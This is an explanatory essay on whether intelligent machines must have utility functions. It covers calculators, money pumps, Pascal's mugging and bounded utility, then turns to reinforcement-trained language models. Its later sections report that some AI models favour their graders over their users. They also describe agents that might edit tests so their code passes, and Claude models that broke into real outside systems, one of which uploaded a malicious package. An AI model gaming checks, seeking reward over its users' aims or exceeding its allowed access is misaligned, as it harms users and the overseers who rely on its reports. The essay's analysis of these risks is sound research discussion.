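entirelyuseless2 expected most intelligent machines to do nothing until somebody gave them a job, even if they could do a year's engineering work. In this commenter's usage, having a utility function "just means 'what the thing does in all situations'", so a machine can have one without striving to maximize anything. In most situations, computers compute without trying to do anything in particular in the world, and the commenter thought more intelligence wouldn't necessarily change that.

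### A utility function for a calculator

Any behaviour fits some utility function. If someone presses 2 + 2 = on a pocket calculator, it shows 4. Give "show 4" a score of 1 in that situation, give every other action 0, and do the same for every other sequence of keys. If $\pi(s)$ is what the machine does in situation $s$, the scores are

$$U(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

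The calculator always takes the action with the highest score, so it maximizes $U$ perfectly. A brick does too, if lying still scores 1. Neither is trying to change the world, and instrumental convergence doesn't apply to them. If you take out the calculator's battery, the screen goes blank, which scores 1 in that situation, so removing the battery doesn't lower the calculator's score.

People on LessWrong have disagreed about whether this construction is useful. One defender liked it because it puts very different agents, including humans, into a common form. Critics replied that you have to know what the machine will do before you can write down its scores, so the scores can't help you predict anything. One critic named the construction after the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole.

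This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI must behave like a paperclip maximizer because it must have some utility function. But it also weakens entirelyuseless2's case, because it is a good answer to anyone who infers from the definition that intelligent machines will stay idle. You could write the same kind of function for a machine that turned the Earth into paperclips, with a score of 1 for each step it took. The prediction of idleness therefore depends entirely on what computers have done so far.

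Chess programs are probably the best evidence that more intelligence doesn't turn a computer into a maximizer. They have been far better than any human for many years, and making them faster has never led one to trash-talk its opponent or look for more hardware. A stronger program plays different moves, so its utility function in entirelyuseless2's sense has changed, but it still only chooses among legal moves.

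Programmers fixed that list of moves in advance. A machine that can write and run code has a much longer list, and greater ability can let it use more of those moves. For example, a weak coding agent whose program fails its tests can only try again. A stronger agent might notice that it could edit the tests. Both might have the same aim of getting the tests to pass.

Even if most possible minds are idle, people may still build mostly active ones if that is what customers pay for. Someone on LessWrong asked why an advanced AI couldn't be a computer in a box that answered questions such as which policy would best reduce gun violence. Nothing rules that out, but Cannell thought in 2015 that demand for such machines would be nowhere near that for agents that do people's bidding and make them money.

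### Electrons and people

entirelyuseless2 also argued that people have no coherent preferences, and began with an electron. Let's say that an electron prefers whatever it is going to do. An electron in China still has no preference about which comment somebody writes on LessWrong. It may have local preferences, but it has no coherent preference over all possible things, and humans are the same "for exactly the same reasons". They consist of physical things without preferences about the world, and they follow physical laws that have none either. entirelyuseless2 concluded that a coherent set of preferences is necessarily not among the causes of what people do.

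If this argument worked, it would also rule out paperclip maximizers, because they too would consist of electrons. But a whole can have properties that its parts lack. A calculator can multiply, though none of its transistors can. Many chess programs give each position a score and choose the move that leads to the best-scoring position they can reach. Those scores form a coherent set of preferences over chess positions and cause the program's moves, even though the electrons involved have no preferences.

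A defender could say that the chess program still has no preference about comments on LessWrong. That's true, and many people also have no preference between two strangers' comments. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which connects coherent preferences with utility functions, assumes that an agent can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent. But someone can lack a preference without being indifferent. Someone exactly indifferent between two job offers would take whichever came with an extra dollar, while people who are torn between two jobs usually stay torn even if one offers a dollar more. So human preferences probably have gaps. A machine's preferences could have gaps too, and it could still do a lot of damage if it firmly preferred more paperclips.

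*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a LessWrong post, describes preferences in a way that doesn't start from particles at all. An agent values events that it can think about, such as rain tomorrow, and tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks. The agent is coherent if the value of each event $E$ is the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. For an event that could happen with or without $A$, this means

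$$U(E)=\frac{P(E\wedge A)\,U(E\wedge A)+P(E\wedge\neg A)\,U(E\wedge\neg A)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose rain is worth −10 to you when you have a picnic planned and 0 when you don't, and you have one planned on 30% of rainy days. Rain should then be worth −3 to you overall. If you rate it at −8, your preferences are incoherent, and we can tell this without examining you at the level of electrons. The post's author finds it hard to believe that humans have even an approximate utility function, but easier to believe that they have expectations about events like these.

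So entirelyuseless2's conclusion may be right even though the electron argument fails. Human behaviour is better evidence for it. *Secrets of the eliminati*, an older LessWrong post, compares running out of a burning building with declining to sign up for cryonics, which is freezing your body after death in the hope that future medicine can revive you. The post rejects the argument that people who run from fires must fear death and so ought to sign up. It also rejects the opposite argument, that people who don't sign up can't mind death much and so needn't run, because both assume that one fixed preference about death is behind every decision. (Many people also think cryonics won't work, which would explain the difference without any incoherence.) The post instead treats a preference as a summary of what somebody tends to do. If you eat at six every day, people can say that you prefer to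 eat at six, but this doesn't explain why you do.

entirelyuseless2 similarly allowed that there might be a list pairing each situation a person could be in with what the person would do. That list is a utility function in the broad sense that the comment about idle computers uses. It just isn't one in the strict sense, which requires coherent preferences.

### The money pump

The usual reply is that incoherent preferences lead to losses, so an intelligent agent would get rid of them. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a dollar for any swap to a preferred drink. Starting with tea, they pay a dollar to swap it for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. They now have the original drink and three dollars less, and the cycle can repeat. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump, and many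 people on LessWrong have taken it as a reason to expect advanced AIs to have coherent preferences.

One answer is to refuse to trade with people you don't trust. Another is to adopt a rule against completing a circle of trades. By itself, this rule would leave the drinker holding coffee and two dollars poorer. But a drinker who looked ahead would see that accepting the juice led to paying two dollars for coffee, and would keep the tea. Avoiding this pump takes some foresight, but not a utility function that covers every drink.

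Even if an agent does become coherent, it need not become ambitious. If the drinker settles on tea first, coffee second and juice last, nobody can money-pump the drinker any more, but the drinker still only wants a cup of tea. The calculator's preferences are coherent too. Money pumps can push an agent to make its preferences consistent, but they don't make it care about more things or want them without limit.

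The drinks also show how entirelyuseless2's advice, to become more consistent while staying close to normal, can narrow a choice. All six possible rankings of the three drinks are coherent. Three of them reverse one of the drinker's three original preferences, and the other three reverse two. Coherence alone gives no reason to choose the smaller change. Someone who cares about staying normal would choose it, though the advice doesn't determine which of the three smaller changes is best.

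### Pascal's mugging in numbers

Pascal's mugging was entirelyuseless2's example of consistency going wrong. Say that a stranger demands five dollars and promises to create $10^{30}$ happy lives in return. You think the chance that this is true is one in $10^{20}$. To keep the arithmetic simple, count the five dollars as one unit of utility and each happy life as one unit as well. The expected gain from paying is

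$$10^{-20}\times 10^{30}=10^{10}\text{ units}$$

which is far more than the one unit it costs.

If no outcome can be worth more than a billion units, the expected gain is at most $10^{-20}\times 10^{9}=10^{-11}$ units, however many lives the stranger promises, so you keep your five dollars. You would consider paying only if you thought the promise had a better than one in a billion chance of being true.

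Yudkowsky suggested lowering the probability instead. If there are $N$ people and only one of them can decide the fate of all the others, your chance of being that person should be about one in $N$. A bigger promise then becomes less believable at the same rate as it becomes more valuable. Critics objected that an agent reasoning this way would remain certain that the stranger was lying even after the sky split open on command, when most people would start to doubt it.

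A ceiling on utility also fits what people would choose in less bizarre cases. One such case is a choice between a certain future with $10^{100}$ happy people and a gamble with a 10% chance of $10^{102}$ happy people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. If utility is proportional to the number of people, the gamble has ten times the expected utility. Almost everyone would refuse it, and a low enough ceiling makes refusing the right choice.

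The ceiling has to cover every source of value, though. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defines a bounded utility function as one with a maximum and a minimum value, and the minimum matters because a mugger can make threats as well as promises. A reader quoted in the post pointed out that limiting the value of extra people isn't enough, because if one person's life can get better without limit, the mugger can offer that person unlimited bliss. Another objection is that an agent whose utility is near the ceiling would hardly care about further lives. One commenter on LessWrong didn't want an AI to discount the commenter's own well-being just because a billion other people were already doing well.

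Would a ceiling make a paperclip maximizer safer? Suppose its utility for $n$ paperclips is

$$U(n)=\frac{n}{n+1{,}000{,}000}$$

which gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it. A certain million paperclips is worth 0.5. A 1% chance of a billion is worth only about 0.01, so this machine turns down the gamble that an unlimited maximizer would take. But one more paperclip still raises its utility slightly, and if it wants nothing else, that is enough to keep it working. A hard limit at a million paperclips wouldn't necessarily stop it either. It could still raise the probability that it really had a million, by counting them again and guarding the warehouse.

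An office manager stops getting more paperclips because there are other things to do. A ceiling on the paperclip goal would help more in a machine with several aims, because the other aims would take priority once there were plenty of paperclips. Such a machine would also be closer to what entirelyuseless2 recommended for people than one with a single bounded goal.

### Machines that developers train to act

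Computers can now act without someone programming each step. Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to carry out long tasks. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score. This pushes the model towards getting results, for reasons unrelated to money pumps, and the push doesn't come from intelligence alone.

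A model trained this way might come to want what its users want, or it might come to want high scores. It is hard to tell which, because a good answer usually pleases both the user and the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research separated the two possibilities using versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then looked at which side it took. Later versions sided more with the grader.

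This is evidence against expecting a computer's aims to stay the same as it improves. The later versions had more training and were presumably also more capable, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two. But training on scores is the more natural explanation, since being better at mathematics gives a model no obvious reason to favor whoever grades its work. The run also included no safety training, so released models may seek reward less.

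*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues (December 2026), gives a mathematical framework for explaining why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a model practises on a hundred kinds of task, a trick for formatting spreadsheets may earn points in only one of them, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can earn points in all of them, so training strengthens the habit much more often. If the prediction is right, the broad training that makes a model useful for many jobs could also make it more of a reward seeker. Honesty or carefulness might spread in the same way, but only if graders consistently rewarded it.

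Some trained agents have already acted in ways one wouldn't expect of an idle computer. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

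The false briefing explains part of this, since breaking into a simulated computer harms nobody. It may also explain why the models discounted evidence that the briefing was false. But a more careful agent would have stopped to check, and by carrying on, the models acted a little like a maximizer whose utility function includes only the task. However, people had set the tasks, and a paperclip maximizer that expected its makers to interfere would have had good reason to hide what it was doing.

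None of this amounts to single-minded maximizing. Reward seeking probably comes closest, because a model could carry the same aim into every task. A model that wanted as much reward as possible, for as long as possible, would be much like the paperclip machine, and reward is an easily specified goal of the kind Cannell worried about. But a model that only wanted a good score on its current task would have no reason to use the rest of the Earth's resources once it had the score. Højmark and colleagues measured which side the models took when the grader and the users disagreed. To find out whether a model was a maximizer, researchers would also have to measure how much else it would give up for a higher score, and whether it kept trying after getting the highest possible score.
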